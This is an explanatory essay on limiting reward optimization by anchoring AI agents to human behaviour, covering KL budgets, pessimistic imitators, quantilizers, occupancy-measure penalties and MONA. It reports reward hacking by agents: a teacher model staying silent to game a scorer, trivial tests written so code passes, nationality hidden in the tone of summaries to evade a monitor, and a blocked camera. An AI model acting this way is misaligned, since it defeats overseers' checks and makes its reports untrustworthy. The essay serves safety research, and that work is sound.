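With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Since empty turns use few tokens, the teacher could collect this reward many times. It changed from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence came from starting these habits, and continuing them added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough budget to change the spacing and was less successful at keeping the student silent, but it used nearly all its budget on the same strategy.

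Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same. This halved the average divergence per token, yet empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the less optimized teacher.

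| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

If an agent acting as a teacher does something practically every time and stays within 10 nats of real teachers, then real teachers must do it in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who apologizes for bothering them. They conclude that the agent was probably further from people than from the model of people. This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations, and the inference is weaker for the 10-nat teacher because it wasn't always silent.

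The experiment doesn't show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it would be a simple strategy under any reward. Cohen and colleagues also say that the base model and the training were both too weak to validate the theory directly. No agent waited for a new event and then seized control of its reward.

The experiment does show that an agent with a small budget can push an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern. The pattern here was silence, which came from a flaw in the reward. If the scoring model had given empty replies a score of zero, the teacher would have had no reason to stay silent, though it might have found another trick.

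### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the "pessimistic" imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models of a person. The pessimistic one gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

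A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely models. Suppose an imitator facing a new event on the market has three models of a trader, with weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If α is 0.05, all three are plausible.

| Action | Model A (60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
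| Hold | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Sell | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Place fake orders | 0 | 0 | 20% | 2% | 0 |
| Ask the trader | – | – | – | – | 20% |

With a divergence budget of ln 50, or 3.9 nats, an agent anchored to the ordinary imitator could always place fake orders. No finite budget would let an agent anchored to the pessimistic imitator place even one. If α were 0.2, the pessimistic imitator would exclude model C as implausible and ask only 10 percent of the time. Excluding model C would be a mistake if only that model were right about when the trader sells.

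The guarantee has two parts. First, if α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model remains plausible forever. For example, if the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers accept a 1 percent risk of losing it, α must be below one in 100 million. Second, as long as the true model remains plausible, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Every density ratio relative to the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio relative to the person, so

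KL(π‖person) ≤ KL(π‖pessimistic imitator).

An agent that stays within its budget for diverging from the imitator therefore also stays within that budget for diverging from the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In an unfamiliar situation, the agent may do only what the person might do according to every plausible model.

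#### How often it would ask

An imitator that always asked would satisfy this guarantee and be useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the initial weight of the true model. The sum is finite, so the imitator must ask less and less often.

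They also ran a small simulation in which an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator has about half a million models of the employee's choices, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4 percent of client requests, and no client quit.

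If all the models in the simulation start with equal weight, the bound comes to about 2 × 10^50. The real sum of θ³ must have been no more than a few hundred, so the bound gives almost no information about how often a practical system would ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda are unsure whether a better bound exists. They name two other weaknesses. The true model has to be among those the imitator considers, which is unrealistic when the imitator is copying a real person, and setting α requires an estimate of how much weight the true model starts with.

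#### What stands in the way

Nobody can run this imitator for a realistic range of models, because it would have to track the weights of a vast number of programs. Cohen and colleagues call finding a practical approximation an open question and hope for a major effort by industry. An agent anchored to the imitator must also be allowed to do nothing, since the plausible models may differ so much that every complete policy exceeds the budget. People would then have to remain available to answer its questions.

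Cohen and colleagues also admit that any KL limit strict enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could restrict superhuman intelligence. They offer a way to get "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. The reader argued that the AI would then need a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that if past rewards are a reliable guide to what deserves reward in a new situation, past behaviour is probably a reliable guide to what counts as normal there. The first reader thought that rewards generalize further, because people can recognize a won game of chess, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it.

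The first reader is right that people can often judge a result they couldn't have produced. But a reward for the result usually leaves out the harm done along the way, which is why designers want an anchor. For example, someone who sees that malaria has disappeared doesn't necessarily know what other effects the cure has had.

### Attempts to approximate the remedy

The obvious approximation is to train an ensemble of imitators and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues consider this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. Imitators that learned from the same text may all make the same mistake. Language models also normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so the lowest probability in the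 ensemble would rarely be zero.

Long answers are another difficulty, because the system can stop to ask for help at any word. If the imitators' disagreement gives it a 5 percent chance of asking at each word, it will finish a 250-word answer without help about three times in a million. If the chance is 0.1 percent per word, it will finish 78 percent of the time.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that works with existing models. It doesn't build on the pessimistic imitator, but it also favours outputs that several models consider likely. The operators choose k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method then works as follows:

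1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Ask all k models how likely they were to give that answer.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer fails, start again, and give no answer after R failures.

Suppose one of three models gives an answer containing a hidden security flaw 30 percent of the time, while the other two give it one time in a billion. With s = 2, the method accepts this answer about once in every 100 million times it comes up. In general, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody can check by looking at the answer.

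Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from several sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would produce such an image a third of the time. Their method produced no such image in 30 attempts, although with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 12 percent. It returned no image at all 37 percent of the time when R was 1, but always returned one when R was 4.

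The test was easy because both safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may agree very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with answer length. They expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the set of plausible models outside imitation, with theories of how the world works in place of models of people. If the true theory remains in the set, the probability that an action causes harm is no higher than the most pessimistic theory in the set predicts. A system could use that upper bound to block dangerous actions, whether or not a person might take them.

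#### Making the agent afraid of novelty

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL budget and instead changes what the agent believes about its rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. For example, if the agent sees a one in 1,000 chance that a new event will lead to a reward of −L forever, an L of 2,000 is enough for the mentor to take over.

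No amount of past data can rule out a simple theory about what follows a new event. This weakens an ordinary KL budget, because the agent can exploit the theory that people will start maximizing reward after the event, as in the earlier theorem. The method takes advantage of the same fact. The agent avoids the new event because it can't rule out the theory that disaster will follow. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event with a short description unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required.

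Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that a takeover begins is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step one million. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time. It also acts on its own for a growing share of its steps.

This agent isn't computable either. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, and cite the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues as a sign that networks can learn pessimism. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it can't achieve a result that is simple to describe but beyond all of its mentors. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

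## Why limits on single steps do not limit whole plans

Most useful work takes many decisions, and a limit on each decision does not limit the whole plan in the same way. Suppose a trading agent places 20 orders, and each time people are equally likely to choose either of two orders. A 0.5-quantilizer always places the one with the higher proxy reward. People would place each of these orders half the time, but they would place the exact series of 20 only once in 2^20, or 1,048,576, attempts. The agent places that series every time.

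The density ratio of a plan is the product of the density ratios of its steps, so a limit of 1/q per step becomes (1/q)^T over T steps. To keep every 20-step plan within ten times its human probability, designers would have to set q to 0.89 at each step. For 1,000 steps they would need 0.998, and the agent would do little more than imitate.

### How divergence adds up

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The KL divergence of a whole plan is therefore the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that the agent itself produces:

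KL(whole plan) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|h) ‖ β(·|h) ) ].

Here h is everything that has happened before a given step, and the sum runs over all steps. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which Cohen and colleagues use to relate a language model's divergence per word to its divergence over its whole lifetime. In the example above, each order adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the 20 orders add up to 13.9 nats, about the same divergence as always crashing the market in the earlier example.

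A plan can be very unusual even if its average divergence from human behavior per step is low. An agent could copy people exactly for 999 steps and then take one step that people take once in 1,000 times. Its total divergence would be 6.9 nats, an average of only 0.007 nats per step. The teacher that learned to stay silent also used most of its allowed divergence to start the habit.

Reinforcement learning can change language models in this concentrated way. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to solve problems with checkable answers. The probabilities for the next token had hardly changed at more than 83 percent of positions in one version and more than 98 percent in the other. The team then replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the original model's answers to mathematics problems with the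 trained model's choices, as the original model was writing them. Accuracy rose towards the trained model's level as the number of replacements grew. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the original model's level. On average, the two models differed most near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach. These changes improved the model's answers, but equally few might be enough to turn an agent's harmless plan into a harmful one.

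### Two games and a stock-trading program

Taylor showed the same problem for quantilizers with two identical games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives it as its reward. The base policy picks numbers uniformly at random. If q is 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names a number above 0.875 in both games, while the base policy does so one time in 64. If harm occurs only when both numbers are that high, the agent causes 64 times the expected harm of the base policy.

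The agent could instead treat the two numbers as a single choice and pick at random from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Both numbers exceed 0.875 in one eighth of these pairs, so the expected harm is eight times the base level, which is within the guarantee for single choices. The average total reward is 1.67, compared with 1.88 for the agent that quantilizes separately and 1 for the base policy. The agent that quantilizes separately gets its extra reward from a looser limit on harm. An agent that quantilized the pair with q at 1/64 would earn slightly more and would also cause at most 64 times the base harm.

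Quantilizing separately is safe if the harm from each game doesn't depend on the other. Each game then causes at most eight times its base harm, so the two together cause at most eight times their combined base harm. Harms may not add up this way, however.

Taylor's second example shows how badly the assumption that harms add up across steps can fail. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base policy does either with equal probability. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million orders it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI can create a dangerous AI by choosing orders that match its code. Each of these orders had a 50 percent chance under the base policy, so if harms added up, the trader would be at most twice as harmful as the base policy. But the base policy has only a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of producing that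 series of orders.

An agent that quantilizes each order separately would not write this program, because the reward for a single order gives it no reason to. But Taylor argues that the assumption doesn't rule the program out, so it can't protect anyone from an agent that does have a reason to write it. In a more ordinary case, an agent might buy a little copper every day, in amounts that wouldn't stand out among other traders' purchases, until it controls most of the supply and can set the price.

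### Whole plans or separate steps

Designers can instead limit the probability of whole plans, which protects against harmful combinations of steps as well as harmful single steps. This requires a model of whole human plans, including how a person would respond to whatever happens along the way. A model that predicts one step at a time implies a probability for every plan, but multiplying the step probabilities also multiplies their errors. If the model overstates the probability of each step in some strategy by 5 percent, it overstates the probability of 100 such steps by a factor of 131. Picking from the best thousandth of all year-long plans would also mean generating thousands of them and predicting how each would turn out.

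The alternative is to limit each step and assume that a plan's total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. This is much easier, because developers have plenty of data on single decisions and can score many options for each. It fails when the harm comes from a combination of steps.

Taylor suspected that quantilizing each step is usually harmless and asked whether some intermediate assumption could allow it while ruling out the hidden program. One reader proposed guarding only against harms that a model could learn to recognise, so that developers could train that model alongside the agent.

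#### Kosoy's version for sequential decisions

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to tasks in which each action changes the agent's situation. In this version, an unknown harm attaches to situations and adds up over time. Designers assume only that the base policy causes little of it, at most one unit on average. The agent then maximizes its reward minus η times the harm, for the worst harm that fits this assumption. Kosoy proves that this is the same as maximizing

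average reward − η · max( share of time the agent spends in s / share of time the base policy spends in s ),

where the maximum is over all situations s, and earlier time may count for more than later time. Suppose people control the copper supply on one day in 10,000 and an agent would control it on one day in 100. The ratio is then at least 100, even if every purchase was ordinary.

A quantilizer of this kind does not need to remember how it reached its current situation, though it may need to know how much time has passed. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, it may have to choose at random. Kosoy also gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the number of situations and actions, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

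Kosoy's version still requires costs to add up, but over situations, so the penalty depends on what a "situation" includes. If it includes only prices and shareholdings, writing the dangerous program in Taylor's example does not affect the penalty. If it includes the contents of the file, the penalty is enormous, because the base policy almost never reaches a situation where the file contains that program. But a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, which is too many situations for any computer to work through. The algorithm also has to know how actions change the situation, a requirement Kosoy hoped to relax in later work.

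### Comparing situations instead of actions

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), later expanded into *Correlated Proxies*, applies a similar idea to neural networks. Its penalty depends on how much time the agent and the base policy spend in each situation (the occupancy measure).

They give the example of a self-driving car on a coastal road next to a cliff. The base policy drives slowly and safely, while the proxy reward favours arriving early. Suppose the base policy swerves towards the cliff in one second out of ten million and the agent does so in one second out of 1,000. The divergence is only 0.008 nats per second, but the chance of going over the edge within an hour rises from 0.04 percent to 97 percent. Now suppose the agent's only change is harmless: it accelerates half the time, while the base policy accelerates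 a tenth of the time. The divergence is then 0.51 nats per second, about 60 times as much. A penalty on actions strict enough to keep the car on the road would also stop it from driving any faster.

Comparing the situations that the policies lead to avoids this problem. After a crash, the car spends the rest of its time at the bottom of the cliff, where the base policy almost never takes it, while the faster car is still on the road.

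#### What the comparison guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on differences between actions can guarantee an improvement. For any penalty of the usual kind, there is a task in which an agent's proxy reward rises by more than the penalty, yet its true reward falls below that of the base policy. For situations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

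Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared) is the average density ratio minus 1, taken over pairs of situations and actions. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, and an agent with a proxy gain of 0.9 has a true gain of at least 0.38.

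The guarantee requires designers to estimate r, though they cannot observe the true reward directly. In some tasks, no policy can raise the lower bound above zero, even though better policies exist.

#### Results in four simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in simulations where an unrestricted agent exploits the proxy. One agent controlled self-driving cars and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. It blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could drive freely while the others waited indefinitely. Another set lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a proxy that ignored their political cost. A third gave insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. The fourth, a robot meant to water tomatoes, also got a high reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes looked watered from there.

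The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best strength of each penalty. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on situations and actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
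| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The difference between comparing actions and comparing situations is clearest in the insulin task. An agent could stay close to the base policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin each time, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Limiting the KL divergence between the agent's actions and the base policy's left the agent no better than the base policy, while comparing situations brought its score most of the way to −43.4, the result of training on the true reward.

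The advantage is smaller elsewhere. In the traffic task, the ordinary penalty already achieved most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, every method stayed far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. A variant that compared situations without actions varied widely between runs of the traffic task, with a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty, which designers of a real system couldn't do. But their method worked over a wider range of strengths, so it should be easier to tune.

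For a chatbot, comparing situations makes no difference. The situation is the text so far, and only one series of tokens leads to any given text, so the two KL divergences are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models to use tools or hold long conversations.

Developers can't calculate the divergence between situations directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's situations from the base policy's, much as the reader of Taylor's post had proposed for harms. That network may miss rare situations. The measure also depends on the share of time the agent spends in each situation, so a harmful email that takes one second to send hardly affects it unless the email leaves a lasting trace in later situations.

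### Taking away the reward for planning ahead

Another approach, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), needs no base policy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use it to limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to buy copper today because controlling the market will be profitable next year. Under MONA, later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps. The agent's reward for each step is any immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment, made without seeing the results, of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees why each step is useful. In Taylor's stock-trading example, an overseer would have no reason to prefer selling in one particular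 minute, so training wouldn't teach the agent to write the program.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the third used a simple agent on a grid.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests and a program that passes them without solving the problem | Varied tests and working programs |
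| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary | Neutral summaries and decisions that ignore nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes | Pushing in one box |

In the first task, the overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

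In the artificial loan data, the "right" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their finances only 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without knowing the nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about that much. Ordinary training scored more, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found practically nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's stayed the same.

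In the third task, the agent blocked the camera only when training let it plan far enough ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the training records that DeepMind released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

#### Where the approval comes from

Those MONA figures depend on a perfect overseer, whose approval the researchers calculated from the ideal solution. Heath replaced this overseer with a model trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, and an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat. The low success rate may show only that the agent needed more training, since Heath trained it for 1,536 steps,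 compared with around a million in the original work.

The problem can return if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the overseer passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based its approval on whether the copy made the "right" decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this influenced the copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. But an overseer who never looks at results can keep approving steps that don't work.

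#### The case against KL penalties

Farquhar and colleagues criticise KL penalties because distance from a base policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous, hard to supervise or surprising an action is. They add that developers can't easily set the penalty's strength if they can't tell when an agent is exploiting its reward. They make a similar criticism of quantilizers, which require designers to choose both q and the right base policy.

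They are right about danger, as the car and the insulin controller show, but they overstate the point about surprise. KL divergence measures how much more surprising the agent's behaviour is, on average, to someone who expects the base policy. It measures surprising actions, though it can miss surprising outcomes, such as a car at the bottom of a cliff. Choosing how strong to make the limit is difficult, but MONA has similar difficulties, because its designers have to decide how much the agent may do in one step and whose approval counts.

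#### What MONA gives up

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have seen its value in advance. MONA can still do better than pure imitation. If the overseer's approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn after each step, an agent that optimizes perfectly earns at least as much as the expert, because it can always choose the step after which the expert would earn the most.

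MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful a step is. Shorter steps make such cheating easier to catch, but they leave the model less room to find good solutions. An anchor to human behaviour could help because it limits single steps.

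MONA also does not guarantee that an agent won't cheat over several steps. It removes the reward for doing so, but the agent may have learned to cheat elsewhere or may find a trick whose first step happens to earn approval. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for then-current systems, which could do only limited harm and whose cheating developers could still mostly catch by monitoring. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

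## What staying close to people costs in capability

Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time. It then completes the solution about once in 10^30 attempts. An agent that completes it every time diverges from the base policy by 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. If people cause some disaster one time in a million, an agent that always causes it diverges by only about 14 nats.

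No KL budget for the whole task can both allow that solution and rule out that disaster. With 14 nats, the agent could cause the disaster every time but produce the solution in at most 21 percent of attempts. Keeping the probability of disaster to 2.2 percent means limiting the budget to 0.2 nats, which isn't enough to get even one of the 100 steps right every time. A quantilizer has the same problem, because it would need a cap of 10^30 on the density ratio to produce the solution reliably.

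Cohen and colleagues advise developers to count the total divergence instead of the divergence per word. The total is safer because a low average can hide a disastrous step, but it also makes the loss of capability plain.

### When the cost is smaller

The 69 nats depend on how good the base policy already is at the task.

| Chance that the base policy gets a step right | Chance that it completes 100 steps | Divergence needed to succeed every time |
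|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10^30 | 69 nats |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 10.5 nats |
| 95% | 1 in 170 | 5.1 nats |
| 99% | 37% | 1.0 nats |

In the last row, a quantilizer with q at 0.37 would succeed every time and cause the disaster at most 2.7 times in a million attempts. A KL budget of one nat is much looser and would allow an agent to cause the disaster on about 9 percent of attempts. Still, anchoring sacrifices far less capability when the demonstrators are experts and the task is routine for them.

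The AI also needs to diverge less from human behavior if people can tell when a step has gone wrong. A programmer who gets each function right half the time, but tests it and rewrites it after a failure, finishes 100 functions in about 200 attempts. An imitator of this programmer also finishes them, with no divergence. The full 69 nats are needed only when mistakes stay hidden until the end.

If the base policy gave the disaster a probability of exactly zero, a budget of 70 nats would allow the solution but not the disaster. The pessimistic imitator that asks for help can in theory assign that zero probability, but it also lowers the probability of every useful step on which its models of people disagree, so the solution might require far more than 70 nats.

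### Chess and Go

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games and defeated Lee Sedol. In a game with exact rules and a clear winner, an agent did not need human habits at all.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that self-taught game-playing programs often play in ways that people struggle to understand, even when they can query the program's analysis. They wanted an agent that was strong but still played like a person. For chess, they used three existing models that imitate human play, each trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar strength. For Go, they trained their own imitation model on about 73,000 professional games.

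The researchers then let each imitator look ahead before choosing a move. The resulting agent explored 50 possible continuations, favouring moves a person would be likely to play, and a single setting controlled how strongly it favoured them. The table shows how often each agent's top choice matched the move a person actually made.

| Players | Imitator alone | With search, at the best setting | With search and the weakest pull towards human moves |
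|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

At some settings, the searching agent won over 90 percent of its games against the plain imitator and still predicted human moves better, so its extra strength did not make it less human-like. This is probably because people also look ahead, which the imitators had not fully learned to do. The strongest chess imitator played hundreds of rating points below the people it copied. Search supplied part of what imitation had missed, which also explains why it helped most with the stronger players.

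*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) found a smaller gain from search with a better imitator. Search raised the model's accuracy at predicting human moves from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, with a margin of 0.1 points on each figure. As imitators improve, search may add less strength before it makes their play less human.

Neither result is much evidence about agents far stronger than people. Jacob and colleagues did not test their chess and Go agents against people, and they aimed to match expert play, not surpass it. Their search also corresponds to a penalty on the reversed divergence, KL(β‖π), which offers little protection against rare disasters. They found that the direction of the divergence made little practical difference for their purposes.

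### Games that people play together

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and a player's units can support another player's, so winning without cooperating is very hard. In the version that researchers use most, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3 percent.

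| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a KL penalty towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against imitators of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of three or four points, so they don't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. The same kind of training that did badly here had made DORA superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

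In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that finds the ideal strategy through self-play can't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. A game with cooperation has many workable conventions, and an agent that learns only by playing itself may settle on one that no person uses. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Jacob and colleagues mention a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom even if it could invent a better one.

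The 2021 experiments had already measured this in Diplomacy. With a strong penalty for departing from human play, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a penalty 100 times weaker, it predicted human moves better than an agent with no penalty and scored about 5 percent more when the other players resembled people.

However, Diplodocus's own play was only weakly tied to human play. When it planned a move, it assumed that the other players were penalized for departing from human play, with penalties of various strengths up to 0.1 per nat. For its own moves after the first turn, it used a penalty of 0.0001. Much of its advantage probably came from predicting what people would do rather than from imitating them. An agent can make those predictions without any limit on its own behaviour, so these results are better evidence for training AI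 on human data than for keeping its behaviour close to that of people.

Human conventions are very useful to an assistant that works in an office with people, but not to a chess engine. This suggests that anchoring an AI to human behavior reduces capability least in work that people and AI do together.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

Language models that write out long chains of reasoning learn mostly from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is right or code passes its tests. In March 2025, *DAPO*, a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to where it started. The paper explains that a model can end up far from that starting point as it learns to reason at length, so the restriction "is not necessary".

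DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from near zero to 50 percent on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's earlier run with the same model had reached 47 percent with twice as many training steps. But the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the penalty. The published comparison starts from a simpler method at 30 percent and adds DAPO's techniques one at a time, but it doesn't test the penalty's removal separately. Other methods dropped the penalty anyway, including *UloRL* (2025), which is designed for very long answers.

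Methods like DAPO still limit how far each training update can move the policy. This keeps training stable, but many small updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from human behavior.

#### Moving the anchor

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at the chip company NVIDIA, kept the penalty on divergence in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions, in eight consecutive runs. They argued that dropping the penalty suits models that haven't yet learned to reason, whereas their model could already reason when training began. They set the penalty at 0.0001 per nat. If it applied to a whole answer, a divergence of 69 nats would reduce the reward by 0.007, while a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1. A penalty this small can steady the training, but it can't stop an agent from using a rewarding exploit it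 has found.

Even so, Liu and colleagues found that the penalty could eventually dominate training, so that the model hardly changed any more. They therefore periodically replaced the base policy with a recent copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes the same remedy in ProRL, a closely related method. The survey reports that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps without these resets.

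The model improved by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model had not followed even on easy puzzles.

Resetting the anchor to the newly trained policy removes most of the restraint the anchor is meant to provide. If the best policy under a penalty λ becomes the new base and training runs again, the factor exp(r/λ) applies twice, which gives the same result as a single run with half the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the general rule that k rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of λ/k.

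The trading example without the market crash shows how quickly this adds up. With λ at $20,000 per nat, the agent exploits the price gap on 19 percent of its decisions after one round, 65 percent after two and 97 percent after four. Over the same rounds, its divergence from people grows from 0.45 to 2.2 and then 3.7 nats. Measuring only its divergence from the latest base policy would give a much smaller number.

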